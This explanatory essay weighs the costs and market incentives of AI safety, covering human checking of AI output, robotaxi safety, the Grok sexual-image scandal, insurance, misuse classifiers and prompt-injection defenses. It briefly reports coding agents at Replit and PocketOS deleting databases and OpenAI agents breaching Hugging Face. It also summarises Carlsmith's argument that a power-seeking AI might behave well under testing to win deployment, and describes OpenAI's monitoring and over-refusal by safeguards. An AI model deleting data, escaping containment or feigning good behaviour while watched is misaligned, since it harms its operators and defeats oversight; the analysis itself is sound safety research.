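A quick and thorough check can make a very unreliable system worth using. Programmers often have such a check, because they can run a test on code in seconds. But when checking an answer takes nearly as long as producing it, as with the $9 check, the system could fail slightly more often and still be worth using if the user didn't check at all.

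Checking is worth its cost only when p × s × L is greater than c. The $2 check that catches 90 percent of errors is therefore worth it only if the system fails more than about once in 450 uses. As a system improves, its users will reasonably stop checking, but this is a mistake if their estimate of L leaves out the rare million-dollar failure.

Users could save money by checking only the doubtful answers, if the system can identify them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* calls this ability predictability and measures it as the chance that an agent expressed more confidence in a randomly chosen task it completed than in a randomly chosen task it failed. When an agent scores well, users can rely on its confidence to decide whether to act on an answer, verify it or leave the job to someone else.

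Some errors can't be detected from the output alone. Li and colleagues give the example of a made-up reference, which can have an author, a title, a journal and a year, just like a genuine one. A reviewer has to look it up, because reading the paper more carefully or adding a second reader won't expose it. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that doesn't exist. They also describe a report by the consultancy Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The error came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media.

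A check can also come too late. Li and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a working database while nobody was supposed to change the code. A reviewer would have spotted the problem immediately, but only after the data was gone. For errors like this, s is zero unless somebody approves the action beforehand.

Li and colleagues calculate how far apart a user can space checks on an agent's work during a long task. If the agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, the checks can be up to 13 steps apart and still leave at least an even chance of reaching the next one without an error. For a 95 percent chance, the user has to check every step. For a 99 percent chance, even checking every step is not enough, and the agent itself has to improve.

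In their example of a 100-step task, the agent would have less than a 1 percent chance of finishing without an error if nobody intervened. With eight checks that each repair 99 percent of the errors present, the chance that at least one check leaves an error behind is at most 3.8 percent. A single check at the end would lower that to about 1 percent, because only one check could fail. But that figure assumes a reviewer can fix 100 steps' worth of mistakes as easily as 13 steps' worth, and a check at the end would come too late to stop the agent from deleting a database.

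Human reviewers also get worse at the job. Li and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation", in which automation removes the routine work that keeps people in practice and leaves them the hardest cases. The amount to review is also growing. Google says that AI now generates 75 percent of its new code and that engineers approve it. Using another copy of the same model to review the work would be cheaper, but the copy may well share the blind spot that caused the error.

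### Would people use an unsafe system?

People can also protect themselves by not using unreliable systems. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people to avoid flying rather than planes to crash constantly. Similarly, if developers can't give house-cleaning robots the right goals, the likely result is few profitable robots rather than many cats killed by robots.

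This is a good argument against assuming that a technology that is hard to make safe will do great harm. It amounts to the claim that people apply the break-even formula, at least roughly, and drop systems that fail it. Developers also have their own reasons to be careful. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Boeing's 737 MAX crashes led to about $20 billion in direct costs. Companies do seem cautious about AI agents. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter article from May 2026, predicted that Claude Mythos Preview's record time horizon would not by itself persuade American businesses to hand over control.

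In reply to his own argument, Carlsmith says he is less worried about obviously bad systems than about ones that are "superficially attractive" to deploy. Because these systems are useful and behave well in tests, people could deploy them without noticing that they would go on to seek power in ways nobody intended.

The problem can arise without power-seeking. A pharmacy owner who used the more dangerous prescription checker for a month would probably see no injuries and might well recommend it to others.

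Carlsmith thinks the appearance could be even more misleading with advanced AI. Unlike an airplane, a capable system that wanted to be deployed would have a reason to behave well while people were testing it. More useful systems are also harder to refuse. He compares such systems to a breed of chimpanzee, more intelligent than people, that could design vaccines and win elections but would seize power given the chance. He expects that someone would use the chimpanzees in a pandemic even if everyone knew about the risk.

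The comparison with planes has another weakness. Aviation became safe partly because engineers learned from crashes, and each crash did limited damage. Carlsmith thinks an AI system seeking power would be more like an engineered virus, which becomes harder to contain as it spreads and may leave no chance to learn from the first mistake. In 2021 he estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from such a system by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent. These are personal estimates, and he calls the first highly unstable.

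Choosing not to use a system also doesn't help if it causes harm before anyone has decided to use it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Carlsmith allowed for this possibility, using the term "unintentional deployment" for cases where a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence outside it.

### Why harmlessness isn't enough

The surest way to keep a system from doing harm is to have it refuse every request, and such a system would do very well on some measures of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* scores compliance by the share of tasks in which an agent breaks no rules, such as a ban on destructive actions, so an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score. It would also get a perfect score for consistency, because an agent that always fails gets the same result every time.

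A system that refused every request would have no value, and it would not be safe in Askell and colleagues' sense, since nobody intended it to refuse everything. Most safeguards are less drastic, but they can turn away some harmless requests along with the dangerous ones. Suppose a system gains $10 when it works, loses $990 when it fails, and fails 0.9 percent of the time. It is worth an average of $1 per request. A new safeguard cuts the failure rate to 0.5 percent among the requests it lets through, which raises their average value to $5. If the safeguard refuses one request in five, the average over all requests is $4. If it refuses nine in ten, the average is 50 cents, and users were better off with the riskier system.

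## Why markets reward safety only in part

A safeguard can be worth more to society than it costs and still lose money for the developer that builds it. The developer pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to its customers and to strangers. The developer does recover some of that benefit, since customers will pay more for a product they know to be safer, as Askell and colleagues point out. A company whose products don't hurt people also keeps its reputation, loses fewer lawsuits and is less likely to bring burdensome regulation on its industry.

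According to a standard result in the economics of product safety, a company that cares only about profit will still invest the right amount in safety if two conditions hold. The company and its customers must both know how much harm the product is likely to do, and the company must bear the full cost of that harm.

The right amount is usually less than the most a company could spend. In the pharmacy example, suppose each injury costs $200,000 and the maker of the prescription checker can choose among three levels of testing:

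| Testing per day | Chance of an injury per day | Testing plus all expected harm | Testing plus a tenth of expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 100 | $2,000 | $200 |
| $300 | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $320 |
| $600 | 1 in 2,000 | $700 | $610 |

A maker that bears all the harm will choose the $300 tests, which are also best for the maker, the pharmacy and the patients together. A maker that bears only a tenth of the harm won't test at all. It would have to bear more than a sixth for the $300 tests to save it more than they cost.

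The maker can have a financial reason to run the $300 tests even if nobody sues it. If pharmacies have to compensate injured patients and know how often each checker fails, they will pay up to $1,800 a day more for one whose maker runs the tests, because it saves them that much. But pharmacies usually don't know the failure rates.

### What buyers and developers don't know

A pharmacist can't tell how often a checker will miss something by looking at it. Askell and colleagues compare AI systems to aviation software, which consumers can't evaluate either, and add that a neural network's decisions are notoriously hard to explain. Buyers who wait to see which products cause accidents will find out only after people have been hurt, perhaps irreversibly.

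Suppose half the makers run the $300 tests and pharmacies can't tell which half. A tested checker is worth an extra $1,800 a day to a pharmacy and an untested one is worth nothing extra, so a pharmacy will pay the average, an extra $900 a day, for any checker. Every maker collects the $900, but those who skip the tests keep $300 more. As more makers skip the tests, the premium shrinks and disappears, even though every pharmacy would have paid for the testing.

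Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts one for the work of AI agents, because companies don't check agents enough when liability is weak. A company that checks carefully produces tools, legal precedents and safety knowledge that its competitors can use for free.

A seller can make its claims believable by promising to pay for failures. The same paper expects companies to start selling an "indemnified outcome", meaning finished work with a guarantee, instead of just the agent. The buyer wouldn't have to understand the agent, since the seller would lose money whenever it failed. For now, companies that offer AI legal services often limit their liability in their contracts instead, according to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026). Major technology companies increasingly promote their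 safety measures as a selling point, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), but advertising costs much less than a guarantee.

Developers can be wrong about their own systems too. A company that overestimates how safe its product is will spend too little on testing even if it has to pay for every injury. Regulators who can't measure the risk may be too strict or too lenient.

### Cruise and Waymo

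Markets come closer to fully rewarding safety in self-driving taxis than in most AI products. Customers ride in the cars and so share the risk, crashes are hard to hide, and American operators must report even minor ones to the federal road safety agency.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

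Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began offering driverless rides to the public in 2020 and expanded slowly. In May 2024 it was selling about 50,000 rides a week in a few markets. It now operates in 15 markets, and earlier in 2026 it reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, whereas average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Outsiders can check much of this, because Waymo draws on public crash reports and publishes its methods. The count of three could be too low, since Waymo can't classify a crash as serious until it gets the police report. Analysts have also noted that the cars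 drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Because American drivers kill only a little more than one person per 100 million miles, Waymo hasn't yet driven far enough for a good comparison of deaths.

Waymo probably did better than Cruise because it was more cautious, but California punished Cruise before passengers had the chance to abandon it. The state took away the company's permits, partly because it thought Cruise had not been candid. When General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, it cited the time and money needed to expand, along with growing competition. Waymo's growth doesn't prove that safety is profitable either. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the company completed about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, but drove nearly half its miles without a passenger.

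### Harm to people who never used the product

The woman dragged by a Cruise car wasn't a customer, but her injuries were visible and clearly traceable to the company. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of intimate images that people make of others without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the product's price doesn't reflect.

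Grok, a chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, produced enormous numbers of sexualized images. Its developer, xAI, had marketed it as more permissive than its rivals and in 2025 added a "Spicy Mode" that allowed partial nudity, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Grok sexual images draw rebuke, France flags content as illegal* (2026). In December 2025, xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images. Within weeks, people were using them to digitally undress others in photographs, mostly women but also some children.

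Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh estimated that Grok was producing about 6,700 images an hour that undressed people or were sexually suggestive (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*). One group of researchers put the total at about 3 million (CNA, *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access*). Vergnolle says at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok.

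Musk initially laughed off the trend, according to the Sunday Times' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026). Governments acted faster than the market. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and Britain, France and Italy opened investigations. The company first restricted the image tools to paying customers and then, in mid-January, blocked everyone from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. But in February Reuters found that Grok would still produce such images even after users told it that the person pictured did not consent, and in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the platform was still hosting explicit images.

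This seems worse than a failure to foresee the risk. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had filed three annual risk reports, but none assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

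On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and the former xAI, which SpaceX had bought in February, over sexualised images. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges the companies removed standard safeguards to bring a lagging product to tens of millions of new users. He also alleges that restricting the image tools to subscribers merely made the abuse profitable. The companies have not yet answered these claims in court. In a statement, the AI subsidiary called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

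xAI also blames the users. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI sued a South Carolina man in July for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, and has since brought at least two more such cases. A bill that the US Senate passed in January would let victims sue the people who create nude images of them. Both approaches could deter users, but neither gives the developer much reason to build better safeguards. Anders Bergsten, a Swedish lawyer, called suing a platform "a really difficult and heavy process" for victims.

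An EU ban on AI tools for making such images began to apply on December 2, 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law, because the European Commission has yet to finish its investigation of X under the old one. She argues that if regulators can't enforce the rules in a case involving children, they will struggle even more with disinformation or addictive design.

The episode has cost the developer something. SpaceX said in its prospectus that regulatory action could cut it off from some markets, as had already happened. In August it set aside $354 million for probable litigation losses, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). But SpaceX also faces privacy and patent cases, as Swift (2026) notes in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX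 had revenue of $7.8 billion in the second quarter, so the whole reserve equals about four days of revenue. The final bill could be much larger, since the reserve covers only losses the company can already estimate. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation, and a court has not yet decided how many there were.

Investors don't seem to have been put off by the scandal. Months later, SpaceX expected to raise $75 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to Law360's *SpaceX Launches Plans For Massive $75B IPO*. The company also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so that figure doesn't measure what investors thought of Grok. Anthropic's offering is somewhat better evidence. The company told investors that models had got around restrictions on their access, yet it reportedly received orders for about six times as many shares as it was selling,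 according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

Most of Grok's big competitors had stricter policies, so reputation and existing law may have been enough to restrain them. But a company can make a selling point of what its rivals refuse to do, and such a company may have less reputation to lose. Askell and colleagues cite a study of American car recalls in which Rhee and Haunschild found that highly regarded carmakers suffered more in the market than others.

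### Losses too large to pay

Even if courts held a developer liable for every injury, it couldn't pay more than it owned. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses the legal term "judgment-proof" for someone whose assets are too small to compensate the victims of an accident.

Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $10 million a year would save society ten times its price but leave the company $9 million a year worse off.

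Studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence that companies behave this way. The problem is especially serious in AI legal services, according to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, because young companies with little money often provide them. The largest developers have far more to lose, but the cost of a big enough disaster could exceed their resources too.

Insurance could help. An insurer with enough capital would charge the company in the example about $100 million a year, plus expenses, but far less if the company installed the safeguard, so the company would want to buy the safeguard. But governments would have to make the insurance compulsory, since a judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring against losses it would never have to pay.

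Insurers can also act as inspectors, because they often test a system in simulations before covering it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. But the large policies this would require don't exist yet. The biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover, which the head of one AI insurer said "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of $50 million. In the example, a $50 million policy would pay out an average of $50,000 a year, so the insurer couldn't offer a discount anywhere near the price of a $10 million safeguard.

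Some insurers are moving to limit their coverage of AI. Bloomberg Law reports that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, although few had taken effect. Exclusions that do take effect would leave more businesses to bear their own losses, which might make those businesses choosier about the systems they buy, if they could tell which ones were safe.

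Cyber insurers, by contrast, often promise to pay for attacks that use AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, or nothing if there was no attacker. In April a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's databases and their backups in nine seconds, using access it already had.

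Insurers also worry about many customers filing claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's mistake. Copies of a model tend to fail together, so the most damaging failures may be the hardest to insure.

Good insurance may not make a company safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer hiring lawyers to hiring safety engineers. The lawyers may keep an investigation's findings secret so that they can't be used as evidence of negligence, which prevents other companies from learning from the accident. The paper points to signs of this in cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI.

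### Whether commercial pressure is enough

Some people in business would leave AI safety largely to the industry. Karen Webster, chief executive of the news site PYMNTS, argues that the leading developers already have the money and knowledge to govern their own models, according to the site's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*. Chris Selland, who teaches entrepreneurship, favors industry-run oversight like that of FINRA, the body that regulates American stockbrokers. However, federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA and a government agency supervises it, so that arrangement isn't purely private.

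Some theoretical work supports relying on competition. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several companies that build products on one provider's language model, such as travel agencies with a customer service chatbot. Mistakes cost the agencies money, through lost reputation or fines. Competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because an agency that reduces these costs can also take customers from the others.

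The company that supplies the underlying model may spend too little on safety, though. Its safety work helps every agency, but the fees it negotiates with them recover only part of that work's value. Tsoy's economic model assumes that every accident costs one of the agencies money. It leaves out catastrophic risks, and an agency would ignore harm to outsiders unless it led to a fine or bad publicity.

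Business customers may not put much pressure on developers either. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that most businesses don't use the most advanced models and wouldn't stop adopting AI if newer ones were delayed. If so, a developer could spend longer on testing without losing many business customers. But PYMNTS cites an index showing that the top 1 percent of businesses provide the vast majority of AI companies' business revenue, and those customers may be less willing to wait. Mikhailov's remark is also not evidence that businesses would pay extra for longer testing.

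Other industries do produce safe products for profit, and Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies don't cut corners to beat one another to market. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers together penalize those companies for their failures. AI companies face weaker pressure from all three. Victims who don't notice the harm, like some of those in Anthropic's break-ins, can't sue or complain.

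Profit isn't a developer's only motive. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers to examine something like a worst case, but they say that the people who run and work for AI companies often care about the effects of what they build. Grok's history suggests that customers shouldn't count on that concern at every company.

Government intervention can also go wrong. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards increase investment in safety, but strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can move to another country fairly easily, and that badly designed rules can increase the danger. Liability can make companies too cautious when nobody knows how large the risks are.

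Still, customers alone probably can't supply the missing incentive. They can reward a developer only for safety they can see, and much of what a safeguard does is invisible to them. Someone using a chatbot notices when it refuses a harmless request, but never learns about the fraud or break-in that the same safeguard prevented.

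## What safeguards cost

Refusals are one of the few safety costs that users notice. Developers pay most of the others and seldom publish the amounts. Leaving delay aside, making a system safer can cost the following:

| Cost | Who bears it | When it grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff who would otherwise improve the system | Developer | With each new model |
| Testing | Developer | With each new model |
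| Computing power | Developer, or customers through higher prices | With every use |
| Tighter limits on what the system may do | Users and the developer's own researchers | With every task the limits affect |
| Lower performance | Users | With every use |
| Refusal of legitimate requests | Users whose requests look suspicious | With every refusal |
| Compliance with the law | Developers and business users | With each system, and often each year |

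Whether a safeguard's cost grows with use can matter as much as the size of the cost. A test that costs $10 million adds a cent to each use of a system that people use a billion times, but $10 if they use it only a million times. Extra computing power costs about the same per use no matter how often people use the system.

### Classifiers against misuse

Some of the best measurements concern Anthropic's classifiers, smaller models that monitor conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the reply as Claude writes it and can cut it off. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. For instance, the list permits explaining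 the properties of household chemicals but not helping someone acquire restricted ones.

An early prototype refused many more requests than later versions because the team had put robustness first. In automated tests, the improved version stopped more than 95 percent of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, compared with 14 percent for Claude alone. It used 23.7 percent more computing power to answer requests. In a sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few for a precise estimate. The increase also includes any requests that deserved to be refused, though these were probably rare in ordinary traffic.

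The average doesn't show whose requests are refused. If chemists and biologists sent 1 percent of all requests and received all the extra refusals, the classifiers would block 38 percent of their requests. The real pattern is surely less uneven, but these classifiers will block a pharmacology student more often than someone planning a holiday.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced both costs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the earlier pair of classifiers with a single one that read each reply together with the request. This gave better protection but cost about 50 percent more to run. They then added a cheaper classifier in front to screen all traffic and pass on only the most suspicious tenth. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper. Finally, they replaced the first screen with a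 probe, a simple calculation on internal signals that Claude already produces while writing.

The finished system cost a fortieth as much to run as the single classifier. In a trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges. Testers still found serious gaps in it less often than in any other version.

If the original pair of classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing bill, the single classifier added about 36 percent and the finished system adds about 1 percent. These figures are rough because the team compared versions that used different models, but a reduction this large changes which risks are worth guarding against. Suppose that answering a request takes one cent of computing power and that a legitimate answer is worth $1 to the user. Counting both added computing power and lost answers, the original pair costs about 0.62 cents per request and the finished system about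 0.06 cents. If one request in 100 million would otherwise lead to serious misuse, and the classifiers always prevent it, the original pair is worth having when the average harm exceeds about $620,000, and the finished system when it exceeds about $60,000.

Testing these systems also took work. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent about 4,720 hours, or a little over two years of full-time work for one person. Testing the finished successor took over 1,700 hours. This testing costs little compared with training a frontier model, but a developer has to repeat much of it whenever the model or the safeguard changes.

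### Protecting agents from hidden instructions

An agent that reads emails and web pages may come across instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. A defense can stop the agent from obeying the attacker and also stop it from finishing its real job. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives results for a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel. With hidden instructions planted in the data, the agent did as follows:

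| Defense | Users' tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- |
| None | 61% |
| Detector that screens incoming text | 32% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 66% |
| Repeating the user's request | 70% |

The detector prevented the agent from completing nearly half of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The two simpler defenses did not reduce task completion overall, because an agent that ignores an attacker is more likely to finish its work.

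These scores may not reflect ordinary use, because the agent was under attack in every task. Attacks are rarer in ordinary use, so a defense has fewer chances to prevent failures, but it can still raise false alarms. One task in the benchmark is also impossible, because the agent has to pay a bill but the planted instructions have overwritten the payment details.

Training can sometimes improve usefulness and security together. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. Training on examples raised the share of tasks the model completed under attack from 25 to 32 percent and cut the attackers' success rate from 4.2 to 0.9 percent. A further round of training, which taught the model to prefer some answers to others, eliminated the remaining successful attacks but lowered the completion rate to 28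 percent, losing about half of the gain. The margins of error overlap, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

CaMeL, a defense introduced in 2025, is much stricter. The agent writes a program for the job before it sees the data the program will handle, so instructions hidden in the data can't change the program. This makes the agent less flexible. An ordinary agent can read a software tool's output and then work out how to use it, but a CaMeL agent needs the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the method to groups of agents, found that CaMeL agents needed fuller descriptions of their tools to be reasonably useful on either of two benchmarks. The original evaluation of CaMeL also required fuller descriptions.

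*Can CaMeLs Talk?* treats writing these descriptions as a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for a company whose agents use a few dozen stable tools, but less so for an agent meant to handle any website it finds. Planning in advance also works better for paying a known bill than for a request such as "do everything on the list in this email", where the agent can't know the steps until it has read text it isn't supposed to trust.

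### The "safety tax" on reasoning

Safety training can also make a model worse at other things. Researchers call the loss an alignment tax or a safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Let J₀ be the model's score on reasoning tests before safety training and J₁ its score afterwards. Then:

Safety tax = J₀ − J₁ if the score falls, and zero otherwise

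If a model solves 80 percent of test problems before safety training and 74 percent afterwards, the safety tax is 6 percentage points. Even a tiny tax can matter in long tasks. If an agent's accuracy falls from 99.9 to 99.8 percent per step, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake falls from about 90 percent to 82 percent.

*Safety Tax* (2025) traces the trade-off between safety and reasoning to the order in which developers train reasoning models. Training a model to reason makes it better at solving problems but less safe. Safety training afterwards restores its safety but weakens its reasoning. The experiments used two sets of safety examples, and according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), greater safety went with a greater loss of general ability.

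This comparison starts with a model that reasons well but has become less safe. If that model is too dangerous to release, users lose nothing when its developer trades some reasoning ability for safety, unless another method would have made it just as safe while preserving more of that ability.

Researchers disagree about whether the tax is avoidable. The survey defines it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause in general performance, and finds that even the methods that reduce the tax leave a slight loss. *SAVeR$^2$* treats a tax of zero as possible and aims for it. Its method teaches a model to reason about safety, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty, then rewards the model for answers that pass automatic checks. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other approaches, including training on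 safety examples with shorter reasoning and freezing the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning.

The results vary, which suggests that the tax depends heavily on the method and that "inevitably" is too strong. But most of this work is on models that outside researchers can retrain, and the tax on a frontier developer's own models could be higher or lower.

### What companies now spend

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would move more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. Mathur reports that most of the first group came from teams that train and run its models. The second group includes some of its senior technical leaders. These employees would otherwise have been making Claude more capable, so their salaries understate what the company is giving up. By the time of the announcement,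 it had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total doesn't show how serious the issues were or how long each took to fix. Amodei said it was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. The company has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own.

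OpenAI has described its safety spending mostly in terms of computing power. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September that the company had shifted between 5 and 10 percent of its computing power from training toward safety, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that this computing power was going to new monitoring systems as well as alignment research.

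According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the models it covers. Detectors check every token (a word or part of a word) that a model produces and pass worrying output to automated investigators, which use more computing power. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are supposed to pause the run unless they can rule out a problem within 30 minutes. False alarms can therefore take up working time as well.

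The 20 percent applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors. In August the company required monitoring when its stronger models used tools during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, or during evaluations. It also required monitoring whenever Astra, then its most advanced unreleased model, used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed how much of its total computing power it monitors. If it monitored a quarter, monitoring would add 5 percent to the total, the low end of Chen's range.

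Tighter limits slowed OpenAI's researchers as well. After the Hugging Face breach, the company paused research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided one by one which could resume. In mid-August, many of the jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell 59 percent under the new controls, but that greater use of other models made up for about 85 percent of the drop. The net loss was only about 9 percent of what Astra-class models had been using. Researchers probably lost more from having to use weaker models than from the drop in computing power.

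Going without these safeguards had also been expensive. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face breach. That estimate excludes staff time, the delayed research and the hacked companies' losses.

Companies don't always spend what they announce. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never kept the promise and turned down the team's requests for computing power. Chen's figure may well be accurate, but outsiders can't check it or see what OpenAI counts as safety.

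### Complying with the law

In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated the cost of compliance for a typical "high-risk" system, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. For a system priced at about €170,000, the supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the law's requirements and possibly another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, for a total of about 5 to 9 percent of the price. The business using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where the law required it, so within about two years it could have spent more than the supplier.

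The Commission made these estimates before ChatGPT existed and before lawmakers had settled the final text. They are of little use for estimating what a frontier developer would pay under the law Amodei proposes, which would add independent tests, audits and evaluators with access like an employee's. Compliance costs also overlap with the other costs, because a company that already tests its systems properly needs to pay only for the extra paperwork and outside checks. The fixed costs of compliance will be hardest to bear for a small company that sells only a few copies of its software.

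### Safety work that improves the product

Training on human feedback is the best-known case of safety work that made a product better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how researchers at OpenAI retrained GPT-3. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts, and the researchers trained the model to produce answers that people would rank highly. They wanted it to do what users meant without inventing facts or producing offensive text.

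People preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Retraining the largest version took less than 2 percent of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, though that figure leaves out the wages of the people who wrote and ranked answers for the retraining. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with much the same method, and it's hard to imagine the original GPT-3 attracting nearly as many users.

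This training made the model much more useful to most people, but Ouyang and colleagues saw its scores fall on some standard language tests. They recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes later work by Lin and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can weaken translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The most effective remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model.

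Human feedback improved the product because it addressed safety as Askell and colleagues define it. Users want a model that follows their instructions, so a developer can hope to recover the cost of this work through sales. But a classifier that stops someone else from making a chemical weapon may be mainly an expense for the developer.

Safeguards may indirectly help companies hire. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that rivals became more interested in a practice once candidates had turned them down over it. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers. He also acknowledges that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

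### Which costs can fall

Individual safeguards often become more efficient quickly, as Anthropic's classifiers did. Once a developer publishes a more efficient method, others can adopt it without repeating the research. The safety tax on reasoning should also fall if the newer training methods work on the largest models. AI can also take over some of the labor. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, and Claude already helps Anthropic write more secure software.

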